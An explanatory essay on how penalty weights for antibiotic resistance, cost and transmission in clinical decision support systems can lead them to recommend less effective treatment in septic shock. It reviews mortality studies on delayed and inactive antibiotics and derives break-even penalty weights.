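# When penalties for resistance, cost or transmission override life-saving treatment in clinical AI

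## Sepsis, antibiotics and the price put on harm to others

Clinical decision support systems are computer programs that recommend tests or treatments for individual patients. Some that recommend antibiotics consider the patient's chance of recovery but also subtract a penalty for the harm a drug may do to others, mainly by favouring bacteria that the drug can no longer kill. A treatment's effects on people other than the patient are called externalities. Penalising harm to others is often reasonable, but if the designers set the penalty too high, the system can advise against the drug that the patient needs to survive.

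In an invented case, a man of 70 reaches an emergency department with a urinary infection that has spread to his blood. His blood pressure stays low after fluids, and he needs drugs to hold it up. Nobody knows yet which bacterium is responsible. The hospital's system compares two intravenous antibiotics, cefazolin and piperacillin-tazobactam, which acts on a much wider range of bacteria. *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection* (Howard, Green and colleagues, 2026) drew on Boston hospital records in which 57.9% of urine cultures grew bacteria susceptible to cefazolin and 94.4% grew bacteria susceptible to piperacillin-tazobactam. Piperacillin-tazobactam is clearly the better choice for this patient, but the designers have given it a resistance penalty large enough that the system ranks cefazolin first. If they also give cefazolin a large enough penalty, giving no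 antibiotic scores best, because leaving the patient untreated incurs no penalty.

Howard and colleagues designed their algorithm to guard against this outcome by giving more weight to the drug's chance of working as the illness worsens, a safeguard that the system in the example lacks.

### Sepsis and the first antibiotic

The man has septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to infection. This definition dates from 2016. An earlier definition, from 1992, used general signs of inflammation. According to *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*, it was poor at distinguishing patients who would go on to organ failure or death from those who would not.

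*Development Process of a Clinical Decision Support System for Empiric Antibiotic Therapies* (Schmiegel, Marchi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current criteria for sepsis. Doctors score six organ systems and diagnose sepsis when an infection raises the total by at least two points. In septic shock, blood pressure stays too low without vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels), and lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, exceeds 2 millimoles per litre of blood even after adequate fluids. Up to 40% of patients with septic shock die. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott and colleagues, 2026), the international guideline for adults, estimates that there are about 49 million cases of sepsis and 13 million deaths from it each year.

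Antibiotics are the main treatment for sepsis caused by bacteria, and in septic shock each delay in giving one that works lowers the chance of survival. Finding out which drugs work takes several days, because the laboratory has to grow the bacteria from a sample and then test drugs against them (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020, *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*). The first treatment is therefore empirical, meaning that the doctor starts it before tests have identified the microbe and the drugs that work against it. The treatment is called active if the laboratory later finds the microbe susceptible to the chosen drug, and inactive if it finds the microbe resistant. A patient given an inactive treatment has spent those days with little or no help from it.

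Coverage is the probability, at the time of prescribing, that the drug will be active against the infection. It depends on the patient as well as the drug. A recent hospital stay, an earlier course of antibiotics or a previous resistant infection can lower it, so a model that accounts for these factors can predict coverage better than a hospital-wide average.

Broad-spectrum antibiotics act on many kinds of bacteria and narrow-spectrum ones on few. In *A sepsis treatment algorithm to improve early antibiotic de-escalation*, Bucheeri, Elligsen and colleagues (2023) ranked five common hospital drugs from broadest to narrowest: meropenem, piperacillin-tazobactam, ceftazidime, ceftriaxone and ciprofloxacin. A broader drug is useful while the bacterium is unknown, because it acts on more of the bacteria that could be causing the infection. Against a bacterium that both drugs kill, the broader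 one may be no more effective than the narrower one.

### How antibiotic use selects for resistance

A patient's body can hold both susceptible and resistant bacteria, which compete for space and nutrients. An antibiotic kills the susceptible ones and leaves the resistant ones room to multiply. *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward* (Lee and Liu, 2026) models this competition with equations in each of 200 simulated patients. In the model, as often in nature, resistant bacteria grow more slowly than susceptible ones when no drug is present, which is why using less of a drug might let susceptible strains recover. Resistant bacteria also pass to other patients, directly or through contaminated surroundings, so treating one patient can change which drugs work for another.

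Broad drugs do more of this damage because they act on more species, including harmless ones in the gut. They can also hurt the person who takes them. *Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management*, a review, lists kidney damage and infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, among the risks of overuse. These harms should be counted among the treatment's risks to the patient. The ecological cost of a course is the estimated future harm from the resistance it promotes.

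Worldwide, that harm is very large. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Antimicrobial Resistance Collaborators, 2024) attributes 1.14 million deaths in 2021 to resistance, meaning deaths that would not have happened had the same infections been susceptible. *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (World Health Organization [WHO], 2026) reports that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant. That figure covers infections that countries reported to WHO's surveillance network, and many countries reported none.

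In 2017, WHO sorted antibiotics into three groups, Access, Watch and Reserve, to guide prescribing. GARDP, a partnership that develops new antibiotics, describes Access drugs as first or second choices that work well with little potential for resistance. Watch drugs are first or second choices for a limited set of infections and are more prone to resistance. Reserve drugs are a last resort for life-threatening infections with bacteria that resist several drugs. Cefazolin and gentamicin are in Access, while piperacillin-tazobactam, ceftriaxone and meropenem are in Watch. The United Nations General Assembly wants Access drugs to make up 70% of the world's antibiotic use by 2030.

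WHO's *The selection and use of essential medicines, 2025* (2025) presents the groups as a tool for monitoring use and setting targets, which are tasks for hospitals and countries. The groups don't include a numerical penalty to apply to one patient's treatment. A designer who wants one has to get it elsewhere, as Howard and colleagues did by asking 49 British clinicians to rank fictional antibiotics. The groups are also coarse. A penalty based only on Watch status would be the same for ceftriaxone and meropenem, although Bucheeri and colleagues place meropenem three steps higher on their ladder.

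### The objective and its penalties

Most systems that price harm to others do some version of the same sum. They estimate what each option is worth to the patient, subtract a weighted penalty for each kind of harm to other people, and recommend the option with the highest total. For an option $a$, which may be a drug, a combination of drugs or no antibiotic,

$$\text{Score}(a) = B(a) - w_R\,R(a) - w_C\,C(a) - w_T\,T(a).$$

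Here $B(a)$ is the expected benefit to the patient, net of side effects. $R(a)$, $C(a)$ and $T(a)$ are the expected harms through resistance, cost and transmission. Each $w$ is a penalty weight that converts one of these harms into the units used for the patient's benefit. If $B$ is a chance of survival and $C$ is in dollars, then $w_C$ is the chance of survival that the system treats as worth one dollar, whether or not anyone has made that explicit.

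The resistance penalty represents ecological harm. This harm falls on the next patients on the ward and on strangers years later, hardly any of whom can be identified in advance. Bolton, Badea and colleagues (2022) argue in *Developing moral AI to support antimicrobial decision making* that a prescribing system must balance the patient's needs against those of "wider and future society", and most designers try to do this through the resistance penalty. Part of the harm returns to the patient, whose own next infection may be resistant, and strictly that part belongs in $B$.

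It is hard to put a figure on the harm that antibiotic resistance does to other people. Health economists have tried adding the cost of treating later resistant infections, or a flat cost to society for every antibiotic consumed. *Economic evaluation of antimicrobial resistance in curable sexually transmitted infections* applies both methods to gonorrhoea.

The cost penalty represents the price of the drug and sometimes of the care that goes with it. The hospital, the insurer or the taxpayer pays, and the same money could have treated other patients. The penalty need not favour the cheaper drug. Lee and Liu count the cost of treatment failure as well as the price of the drug, since a patient who does not recover uses more care.

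The transmission penalty, $T$, represents infections that pass from this patient to neighbours, staff and visitors because of the option chosen. For example, moving an infectious patient to an operating theatre may expose people who would otherwise have been safe. $T$ can also change sign and become a benefit of treating, because a drug that clears the infection sooner shortens the time in which the patient can infect others.

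Lee and Liu's published objective is close to the general formula: weighted treatment effect minus weighted penalties for resistance, cost and adverse effects. It has no separate transmission term, because spread between patients shows up in the ward's level of resistance. Their resistance penalty is

$$R = \eta\,(\rho_i + 20\,\rho_p^2),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the resistant share of the patient's own bacteria, $\rho_p$ is the average of that share over the ward, and $\eta$ sets the overall strength. When the ward average is one half, the ward's part of the bracket comes to 5, while the patient's own part can never exceed 1. Most of what the simulated prescriber pays, then, is for the state of other people's bacteria. None of this is visible in the headline weights, which for half of the simulated prescribers are 1.9 on efficacy and 1.8 on resistance. Lee and Liu themselves warn against reading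 those two numbers as near-equal importance, since the terms run on different scales.

A system can also penalise resistance without an explicit weight. *Using machine learning to guide targeted and locally-tailored empiric antibiotic prescribing* describes a model for a Cambodian children's hospital that estimates the chance that ceftriaxone will fail. If doctors moved to a broader drug whenever that chance passed 21%, they would catch all 15 children with resistant infections in the test data and overtreat 14 of the 33 whom ceftriaxone would have helped. Whoever chooses the 21% threshold also decides how much weight to give overtreatment, and that weight can be calculated from the threshold.

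A system can withhold treatment only if "no antibiotic" is among its options. Howard and colleagues assume that the doctor has already decided to treat, and Lee and Liu's agent must pick one of three drugs. A penalty in systems like these can therefore lead to weaker treatment, but not to leaving the patient untreated.

### Why designers include penalties at all

Without a penalty for promoting resistance, the system chooses the broad drug nearly every time. Boominathan and colleagues showed this with records of women in Boston who had uncomplicated urinary infections. In the test data, 11.0% and 19.6% of infections were resistant to the two narrow, first-line drugs, against 6.4% and 6.5% for the two broad, second-line drugs. An earlier algorithm that picked the drug with the lowest predicted chance of resistance therefore prescribed almost nothing but second-line drugs. It very rarely chose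 a drug to which the infection was resistant. If every clinic followed it, the broad drugs would face the heaviest selection for resistance, and their small advantage would erode.

Doctors working without an algorithm are also drawn to broader drugs, because they see the patient who deteriorates on a narrow drug but not the future patients whom resistance would harm. In the same records, doctors chose second-line drugs for 33.6% of the women, and 11.9% of the women received inactive treatment.

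Boominathan and colleagues then added a reward for avoiding second-line drugs and varied its weight. At one setting, their model used second-line drugs in 28.2% of cases and gave inactive treatment in 9.0%. At a stricter setting, the figures were 1.0% and 10.8%. Both settings beat the doctors on both counts, which is a strong argument for penalizing second-line drugs. Moving to the stricter setting meant about 27 fewer second-line prescriptions per hundred women and about two more inactive treatments. Many people would accept that trade-off in an uncomplicated bladder infection, where an inactive first drug usually means more days of discomfort and a second prescription. In septic shock, the two extra inactive treatments could mean two deaths, so the right choice would differ even if the trade-off between coverage and second-line drug use were the same.

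### Justified and overriding penalties

A penalty is overriding if it makes a system choose a treatment clearly worse for the patient's survival, or no treatment. The weight at which the choice changes, called the break-even weight, depends on how much the better drug improves that patient's chance of survival, so the same weight can be overriding for one patient and harmless for another.

Many penalties are justified. If two drugs would work equally well, a resistance penalty that selects the narrower-spectrum one does not harm the patient. Antibiotics do not act on viruses, so for a viral cold their side effects are enough to rule them out, even without considering resistance.

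Some evidence suggests that doctors can often narrow antibiotics without harm even when they suspect sepsis. Bucheeri and colleagues ran their algorithm on 107 patients with suspected sepsis in a Toronto hospital. It chose the narrowest drug that reached a set level of predicted coverage, which was narrower than what the doctors had given in 52 cases (48.6%) and broader in 10. The doctors' drugs and the algorithm's were each active in 12 of the 17 patients whose blood cultures confirmed an infection, but 17 patients are too few to rule out a real difference. The doctors never saw the recommendations, and most of the patients were not severely ill. The result supports narrowing for the ordinary patient with suspected sepsis, but it provides little evidence about patients in shock.

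The current guideline, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines*, draws similar distinctions without a formula. The panel suggests withholding antibiotics and monitoring closely when infection is unlikely and the patient is not in shock. If the patient is in shock, it recommends immediate treatment, ideally within an hour, even if infection is only possible. It suggests covering a multidrug-resistant bacterium when the patient's risk of having it is high and advises against doing so when the risk is low. Once test results arrive, it recommends narrowing or stopping the antibiotics, which limits some of the ecological harm without risking an inadequate first dose. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence for all of this advice as very low.

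A doctor who follows the advice on resistant bacteria will still occasionally leave a dangerous one uncovered, because "low risk" does not mean zero risk. Accepted practice already allows some small loss of coverage, so whether a penalty is justified or overriding has to depend on the tolerance, which is the loss in survival that a rule accepts when it treats two options as equal. Where to set the tolerance is debatable, but the man with septic shock is not a borderline case, since choosing cefazolin would reduce coverage by 36 percentage points.

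## What delayed or inactive antibiotics do to a patient with sepsis

A penalty can harm the man with septic shock by leading the system to advise waiting for more tests, which delays his first antibiotic, or to choose a drug that does not work against his bacterium. How much harm either does depends on how many deaths doctors prevent by giving an active drug promptly. Researchers cannot ethically assign patients with sepsis to an inactive drug, so nearly all the evidence comes from records of how doctors treated their patients.

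### The cost of an hour

Liu, Fielding-Singh and colleagues (2017), in *The Timing of Early Antibiotics and Hospital Mortality in Sepsis*, studied 35,000 patients from 21 Californian emergency departments who all received an antibiotic within six hours. After adjustment for age, other diseases, vital signs and laboratory results, each hour of waiting was associated with a 9% rise in the odds of dying in hospital (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving). Mortality rose with each hour by 1.8 percentage points in septic shock, 0.4 points in severe sepsis and 0.3 points in sepsis. These labels follow older definitions, in which "severe sepsis" meant infection with signs of failing organs or poor circulation, which is close to what doctors now call sepsis without shock.

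An hour's delay adds more to the absolute risk of death in patients with shock, mainly because their risk is already much higher. In the Californian records, 26.0% of patients with shock died, compared with 3.9% of the mildest group. A 9% rise in the odds of death adds about 1.7 percentage points to a risk of 26% but only about 0.3 points to a risk of 3.9%. This accounts for nearly all of the difference that Liu and colleagues reported. A system could therefore use the same relative effect for every patient and still get the absolute benefit roughly right, as long as it estimates each patient's starting risk well.

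*Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017) found a smaller effect in 49,331 patients at 149 New York hospitals. The odds of death rose by 4% for each hour before the antibiotic, and the increase appeared larger in patients on vasopressors. Completing all the early steps the state required (a blood culture, a lactate measurement and a broad-spectrum antibiotic) at six hours instead of within the first hour was associated with about three more deaths per hundred patients, or about 0.6 percentage points per hour.

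The harm from delay may not build up evenly. In *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock*, which covers 15,317 emergency patients, the estimated risk was lowest with treatment at around half an hour and rose noticeably only after about three hours. ACP Hospitalist's *Door to antibiotic time associated with one year mortality among sepsis patients* (2019) summarises a cohort that also showed a difference at three hours. Patients who waited longer than that had 27% higher odds of dying within a year. The increase for those who waited more than one hour was about as large, but it could have been due to chance.

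Much larger estimates still circulate. *Systematic Review on the Effects of Prompt Antibiotic Treatment on Survival* repeats one from 2006. Kumar and colleagues reported that each untreated hour of septic shock raised mortality by 7.6%. Their patients fell ill between 1989 and 2004, waited a median of six hours for an effective drug, and died in 56% of cases. Liu and colleagues point out that the high estimate probably reflects the slower care of the time and a heavily selected group of patients.

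### Who waits, and why

Doctors treat the sickest patients first, which makes early antibiotics look dangerous in unadjusted data. *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments, time to treatment* reports that, among 1,559 Norwegian patients, 13.6% of those who received antibiotics within an hour died within 30 days, compared with 5.9% of those who received them in the third hour. In the Californian data, each hour of delay was associated with an 11% fall in the odds of death before any adjustment. Adjusting for three levels of severity reduced the fall to 4%, and adding detailed measures of illness turned it into an 8% rise. If the records still missed some of what worried the doctors, the true harm from delay is greater than the published estimate.

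Other patients wait because nobody recognises their sepsis, and this biases the figures the other way. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* used two models to sort 34,087 patients by how likely they were to have sepsis and to develop shock. At one of the two health systems, patients likely to develop shock who had probable sepsis received antibiotics after a median of 1.7 hours. Those likely to develop shock who had only possible sepsis waited a median of 3.0 hours, and 17.7% of them died or went into hospice care. Some of this second group presumably had a different illness that antibiotics would not have helped. An unclear diagnosis can cause both the delay and the death, which makes the delay look more harmful than it is in a simple comparison.

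Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The relationship between sepsis bundle delay intervals and in-hospital mortality*, split the wait into the time before doctors ordered sepsis treatment and the time between the order and the treatment. Both intervals were associated with deaths in hospital. A penalty that favours waiting would affect patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis, so an estimate of harm from delay that includes slow recognition may overstate the harm from the penalty.

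Quick antibiotics can also be a sign of a team that does everything quickly. In New York, an hour's delay in taking the blood culture was associated with the same 4% rise in the odds of death as an hour's delay in the antibiotic, although a blood culture doesn't treat the infection. The two steps usually happen close together, which explains some of the match. An unclear diagnosis could plausibly be a hidden factor strong enough to erase the main result of Seymour and colleagues. They calculated that such a factor would need to be twice as common among patients who finished the early steps an hour later, and to raise the odds of death by more than 35%.

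### The ambulance trial

Random assignment removes these problems, and the large Dutch PHANTASi trial, published in 2018, used it to treat some patients earlier than usual instead of making others wait. Ambulance crews gave an antibiotic to randomly chosen patients with suspected sepsis, who received it a median of 26 minutes before reaching hospital. The comparison group received theirs a median of 70 minutes after arrival. The analysis included 2,672 patients, and 8% of each group had died by day 28.

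This is weaker evidence against early treatment than it looks. Very few of the patients were in septic shock, and the early group received antibiotics only about an hour and a half sooner. At the Californian rate of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points of mortality per hour, that should have saved roughly one patient in 200. The trial could not have detected an effect that small, because its confidence interval ran from 26% fewer deaths to 24% more, or about two points of mortality in either direction. The trial is strong evidence against a benefit of several points in patients without shock, but it provides little evidence about patients like the man in the emergency department.

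### When the first drug is inactive

Patients given an inactive drug usually wait much longer for an active one. Loiodice, Bailly and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of adequacy of empirical antibiotic therapy for hospital-acquired bloodstream infections*, followed 2,418 intensive-care patients at 330 centres. About half received an active drug within 24 hours of the blood culture, after a median of one hour, and the others waited a median of 57 hours. By day 28, 32.8% of the first group and 40.0% of the second had died. The adjusted hazard ratio was 0.83, so active treatment cut the rate of death by 17%, which equates to a gain in survival of about 5 percentage points.

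If each hour of delay kept adding 1.8 points to mortality, those 57 hours would kill every patient, yet the unadjusted difference was 7 points. These patients differ from the Californian ones, and Loiodice and colleagues excluded anyone with less than a day of follow-up. Even so, either most of the harm occurs in the first few hours or confounding has inflated the hourly estimates. A designer should therefore not estimate the harm of waiting days for laboratory results by multiplying an hourly figure by the length of the wait.

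How often the first drug fails depends heavily on where the patient caught the infection. Ohnuma, Chihara and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Appropriate Empirical Antimicrobial Therapy With In-Hospital Mortality in Patients*, examined 32,100 bloodstream infections at 183 American hospitals, 94% of which had begun outside the hospital. Treatment was inactive in 5.6% of infections with Gram-negative rods, the group that includes *Escherichia coli*, and in 3.0% of those with Gram-positive cocci, such as *Staphylococcus aureus*. In earlier American records of 21,608 patients, which counted only drugs given on the day of the blood culture, the share was 19%. It was 49% among the intensive-care patients above. Resistance drives much of this: even in the American hospitals, 45% of patients with carbapenem-resistant gut bacteria received nothing active at first. (Carbapenems are the class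 that includes meropenem.)

In pooled estimates, the odds of death are about twice as high when the first drug is inactive. *Appropriateness of empiric antimicrobial therapy with imipenem/colistin in severe septic patients* cites an odds ratio of 2.05 from a meta-analysis of 70 studies, and Loiodice and colleagues cite an adjusted odds ratio of 2.02 from a meta-analysis of 125. Single large cohorts show similar or smaller increases. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.46 in the 21,608 American patients, and the figures of Ohnuma and colleagues correspond to odds ratios of 1.9 for Gram-negative and 1.7 for Gram-positive infections. Most patients still survive when the first drug is inactive. In the Gram-negative group, 20.7% of such patients died, compared with 12.8% of those on active treatment.

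A much larger estimate comes from *Antimicrobial therapeutic determinants of outcomes from septic shock among patients with cirrhosis*, which reports adjusted odds of death 9.5 times as high when the first drug was inactive. If half of such patients died on active treatment, that ratio would mean about 90% died without it. None of the large general cohorts found an effect near this size, so a system that applied this number to every patient would greatly overstate the benefit of a broad drug.

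### Which estimates hold up

Confounding also distorts these comparisons, and two studies from 2026 show it biasing the results in opposite directions. Both emulated a target trial. The researchers specified the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then weighted real patients so that the two groups were similar at the start.

*Early best available antibiotic therapy for multidrug-resistant gram-negative bloodstream infections* (Mezzadri, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,412 patients in 19 Asian countries by whether they promptly received the recommended drug for their resistant bacterium. Before the two groups were weighted to make them comparable, they died at about the same rate, probably because doctors had reserved the stronger drugs for sicker people, which hid the benefit. After weighting, 14-day mortality was 18.5% in patients who promptly received the recommended drug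 and 25.6% in the others, a difference of 7.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 11.3).

*Emulating a target trial of early compared with late initiation* (Aslan, Ezure and colleagues, 2026) covers 680 patients in 22 Turkish hospitals. Before adjustment, 14.7% of patients who received active treatment early died within 14 days, compared with 42.9% of the late group. But 68% of the late group had carbapenem-resistant bacteria, compared with 24% of the early group, and more of the late group were already in shock. Highly resistant bacteria tend to infect people who are already very ill, and the usual first drug doesn't work against them, so the unadjusted comparison makes inactive treatment look deadlier than it is. After adjustment, the hazard ratio for death with early treatment was 0.41 at 14 days and 0.66 at 28 days. Both point to a large benefit, but I would not base a system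 on the 14-day figure because the two groups were so different.

Early deaths also distort simple comparisons of active and inactive treatment, because a patient who dies within hours may never get the chance to receive an active drug, and the death is counted against inactive treatment. Loiodice and colleagues avoided this by excluding patients with less than a day of follow-up, although some of those patients may have had the most to gain from an active drug. Aslan and colleagues instead changed each patient's status when active treatment began.

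Adjusting for shock can also remove part of the harm that researchers want to measure, because an inactive drug may let a patient go into shock. Ohnuma and colleagues ran their analysis with and without adjusting for markers of severe illness, and the Gram-negative result was 0.52 both times.

Schuttevaer, Alsma and colleagues (2019), in *Appropriate empirical antibiotic therapy and mortality*, argue that earlier studies do not generally support the assumed benefit of appropriate empirical antibiotics, and that residual confounding explains why their results conflict. A hidden factor that raised both the chance of inactive treatment and the risk of death by about half could account for the entire intensive-care result. Mezzadri and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which rapid laboratory testing led to earlier effective treatment but did not lower mortality at 30 days.

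The best-supported figure is a gain of roughly 5 to 7 points in serious bloodstream infections. The intensive-care and Asian studies reached similar estimates despite using different methods and starting from very different raw gaps. The evidence that the relative effect differs in shock is weaker. Loiodice and colleagues found a hazard ratio of 0.86 (interval 0.68 to 1.09) in patients with shock, about the same as for everyone else. The absolute gain should still be larger in shock because the starting risk is higher.

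An antibiotic that tests active in the laboratory does not guarantee this gain, so a system that equates activity with benefit will overrate some drugs. Among the Asian patients who received recommended treatment for carbapenem-resistant infections, most got polymyxins, old and toxic drugs, and the estimated benefit was too uncertain to rule out harm. In the Turkish hospitals, 28-day survival was almost the same with or without early polymyxin treatment, but much higher with early carbapenem treatment. The MERINO trial also found a difference in survival between two drugs that both tested active.

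### Harm to patients who did not need the drug

Many people who receive antibiotics for suspected sepsis have no proven bacterial infection. In the Toronto study by Bucheeri and colleagues, cultures confirmed an infection in only 37 of 107 patients. Cultures miss some infections, so some of the other 70 patients were infected too, but the rest were exposed to the risks of antibiotics without benefit.

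Besides kidney damage and *C. difficile* infection, Ohnuma and colleagues list allergic reactions, low platelet counts and higher mortality among the harms that studies have linked to broad-spectrum drugs. A needless course can also make antibiotics less likely to cover the same patient's next infection. Farsani, Thandi and Htway (2025), in *Timeliness of Broad-Spectrum Antibiotic De-escalation and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, warn that prolonged broad-spectrum treatment can contribute to deaths and resistance. Pressure to treat quickly can add to these harms. According to the article *Sepsis*, an English payment scheme that rewarded giving antibiotics within an hour increased the use of meropenem and piperacillin-tazobactam, which it was also meant to restrict.

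These harms can justify waiting for the patient's own sake, with no penalty for harm to others, when the diagnosis is doubtful and the illness is mild. Suppose that half of a group of patients have a bacterial infection, and that an hour of tests would identify the other half and spare them antibiotics. At the Californian rates, waiting would save lives overall among patients without shock if a needless course killed more than 4 in 1,000 of those who received it. Waiting is much harder to justify in shock, where a needless course would have to kill more than 18 in 1,000.

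### How much survival is at stake

The table gives plausible ranges for patients who have a bacterial infection. For a patient with suspected sepsis, the expected benefit is the table's figure multiplied by the probability that the patient has such an infection. The hourly figures apply only to the first six hours. For patients in shock, they range from about the New York average to slightly above the Californian estimate. For patients without shock, the range starts at zero because the ambulance trial found no benefit.

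For inactive treatment, the low ends of the ranges come from applying the intensive-care hazard ratios to the starting risks shown, and the high ends come from applying Ohnuma and colleagues' Gram-negative odds ratio. These studies covered bloodstream infections, so the ranges may be too high for infections that have not reached the blood. Deaths from uncomplicated urinary infections are too rare for studies of this kind to measure, so the last row is a judgement.

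| Condition | Assumed mortality with prompt active treatment | Extra deaths per 100 patients for each hour of delay | Extra deaths per 100 patients if the first drug is inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septic shock | 30% | 0.5 to 2 | 4 to 15 |
| Sepsis without shock | 9% | 0 to 0.5 | 2 to 7 |
| Uncomplicated urinary infection | Close to 0% | Close to 0 | Less than 0.1 |

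## How large a penalty must be to overturn effective treatment

Once the survival at stake has a rough size, it is possible to work out how heavy a penalty would have to be before a system gave the man with septic shock the wrong drug. Call the broader drug $b$ and the narrower one $n$, and leave cost and transmission aside. Let $S$ be the chance of survival with each drug, $V$ the value of a survival in the system's units, $R$ the harm through resistance and $w$ the penalty weight. The system picks the broader drug when

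$$V\,S(b) - w\,R(b) > V\,S(n) - w\,R(n).$$

If the broader drug does more ecological harm, this is the same as

$$w < w^* = \frac{V\,[S(b) - S(n)]}{R(b) - R(n)}.$$

As $w$ rises, the recommendation stays with the broader drug until $w$ reaches the break-even weight $w^*$, then switches to the narrower drug. If both drugs offer the same survival, $w^*$ is zero and any penalty selects the narrower drug, as it should.

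The difference in survival is the difference in coverage multiplied by the extra risk of death when the first drug is inactive. For the man in the emergency department, piperacillin-tazobactam's coverage is 36.5 percentage points higher than cefazolin's. *Vasopressor Dosing Trajectories in Septic Shock According to Initial Antimicrobial Susceptibility* cites a recent 28-day mortality of 28.9% in septic shock. If, for illustration, 30% of such patients die on an active drug and 40% on an inactive one, there are ten extra deaths per hundred on the inactive drug, near the middle of the plausible range of 4 to 15. Choosing cefazolin would then result in 0.365 × 10, or about 3.65, more deaths per hundred patients than choosing piperacillin-tazobactam.

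The break-even penalty is easy to interpret when the benefit of treatment and the penalty are both counted in deaths. To recommend cefazolin instead, the system must penalize piperacillin-tazobactam as if one other person died for every 27 courses. The penalty must rise to one death for every 11 courses before the system recommends no antibiotic, if an untreated patient fares about as well as one on an inactive drug.

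The choice between treating now and waiting for a test involves the same comparison. *Battling Antibiotic Resistance* (2019) compares a patient's cost of going untreated until the result arrives, $a$, with the social cost of each prescription, $b$. The drug helps only if the infection is bacterial, so treating is worthwhile when the probability of a bacterial infection, multiplied by $a$, exceeds $b$. The less likely a bacterial infection is, the smaller the penalty needed to make the system wait.

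### A weight from bladder infections

The study of Boston women with uncomplicated urinary infections shows how such a weight works in a real algorithm. Boominathan and colleagues used 15,806 specimens collected between 2007 and 2016, trained their models on the earlier ones and tested them on the 3,941 collected from 2014. The laboratory had tested every specimen against all four drugs under study, so the researchers knew whether each drug would have been active, including the three that the doctor had not prescribed. They gave each drug $a$ the reward

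$$r_\omega(a) = \omega\,Y(a) + (1-\omega)\,(1 - C(a)),$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the drug is active and $C$ is 1 if it is a second-line drug. The weight $\omega$ sits on effectiveness, so a higher $\omega$ means a lighter penalty. At the time of prescribing nobody knows $Y$, and the algorithm uses predicted coverage, $f$, in its place. A second-line drug scores $\omega f(b)$ and a first-line drug scores $\omega f(n) + (1 - \omega)$. The second-line drug wins only if

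$$f(b) - f(n) > \frac{1-\omega}{\omega}.$$

With 88% of the weight on effectiveness ($\omega = 0.88$), a second-line drug wins only if its coverage is more than 13.6 percentage points higher than the first-line drug's. At $\omega = 0.92$, the required margin is 8.7 points. The margin is the same at every level of coverage, so at $\omega = 0.88$ a first-line drug that is certain to fail beats a second-line drug with a 13% chance of working.

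In the test data, ciprofloxacin, the better second-line drug, had coverage 4.6 points higher than nitrofurantoin, the better first-line one. For a woman with average coverage, the choice therefore switches to ciprofloxacin only when $\omega$ exceeds 0.956. At either 0.88 or 0.92 she gets nitrofurantoin unless her history points to resistance. The models could seldom identify such cases. Their AUC, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen susceptible specimen above a resistant one, was between 0.56 and 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Models this weak rarely predict a large difference in coverage between drugs, which helps explain how the stricter setting could beat the doctors while using hardly any second-line drugs.

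Boominathan and colleagues used $\omega = 0.88$ to examine what drove the choice between the two first-line drugs, and 0.92 for a version that could hand a case back to the doctor, but they recommended neither value. They aimed to offer a range of policies, with $\omega$ from 0.85 to 1, and let the user choose. An older method that they tested for comparison adjusts the penalty for each drug until the algorithm prescribes it as often as doctors do, so the penalties depend on current prescribing habits. *Battling Antibiotic Resistance* avoids setting a penalty by looking for policies that treat more bacterial infections with fewer prescriptions. Such a policy is better whatever the values of $a$ and $b$, but this approach offers no guidance when treating more infections requires more prescriptions.

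Another method in the Boston study does not use $\omega$. It sets a coverage threshold for each drug, discards the drugs that fall below their thresholds and chooses from the rest, preferring first-line drugs to second-line ones. If no drug meets its threshold, it prescribes nitrofurantoin. The researchers tried 1,331 combinations of thresholds and kept those that most often gave an active treatment within a given limit on second-line use.

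That fallback can give up far more coverage than the weighted reward does. Suppose that every threshold is 80% and that a woman's predicted coverage is 50% with nitrofurantoin, 79% with ciprofloxacin and lower with the other drugs. The rule would prescribe nitrofurantoin and lose 29 percentage points of coverage, whereas the weighted reward at 0.88 would choose ciprofloxacin. The women who reach the fallback are those with the highest predicted resistance. In septic shock, with the death rates assumed above, a 29-point loss would cause about three more deaths per hundred patients.

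### The same margin in septic shock

Suppose a designer copied the 0.88 setting into a system for septic shock. Boominathan and colleagues did not propose this. They excluded pregnant women, women with abnormal urinary tracts and anyone who had had surgery in the previous 90 days, and nitrofurantoin does not treat bacteria in the blood. But a designer could easily reuse the weight in a system for different drugs and patients.

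With the copied weight, the system would not give the man cefazolin, because his coverage gap is much wider than 13.6 points. It would do so only if $\omega$ were below 0.73. Patients with a smaller gap are at risk, because the system gives all of them the narrow drug. If the narrow drug has 82% coverage and the broad one 95%, 13 more patients in every hundred receive inactive treatment than would with the broad drug.

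If mortality is 30% on an active drug and 40% on an inactive one, using the full 13.6-point margin results in 1.4 extra deaths per hundred patients. At $\omega = 0.92$, the full margin results in 0.9. If inactive treatment causes 4 to 15 extra deaths per hundred instead of ten, the figure for the 13.6-point margin is between 0.5 and 2.0. In uncomplicated bladder infections, where inactive treatment causes fewer than 0.1 extra deaths per hundred, it is less than 0.014. Applying the same weight to the deadlier disease instead of bladder infections multiplies the deaths by about a hundred.

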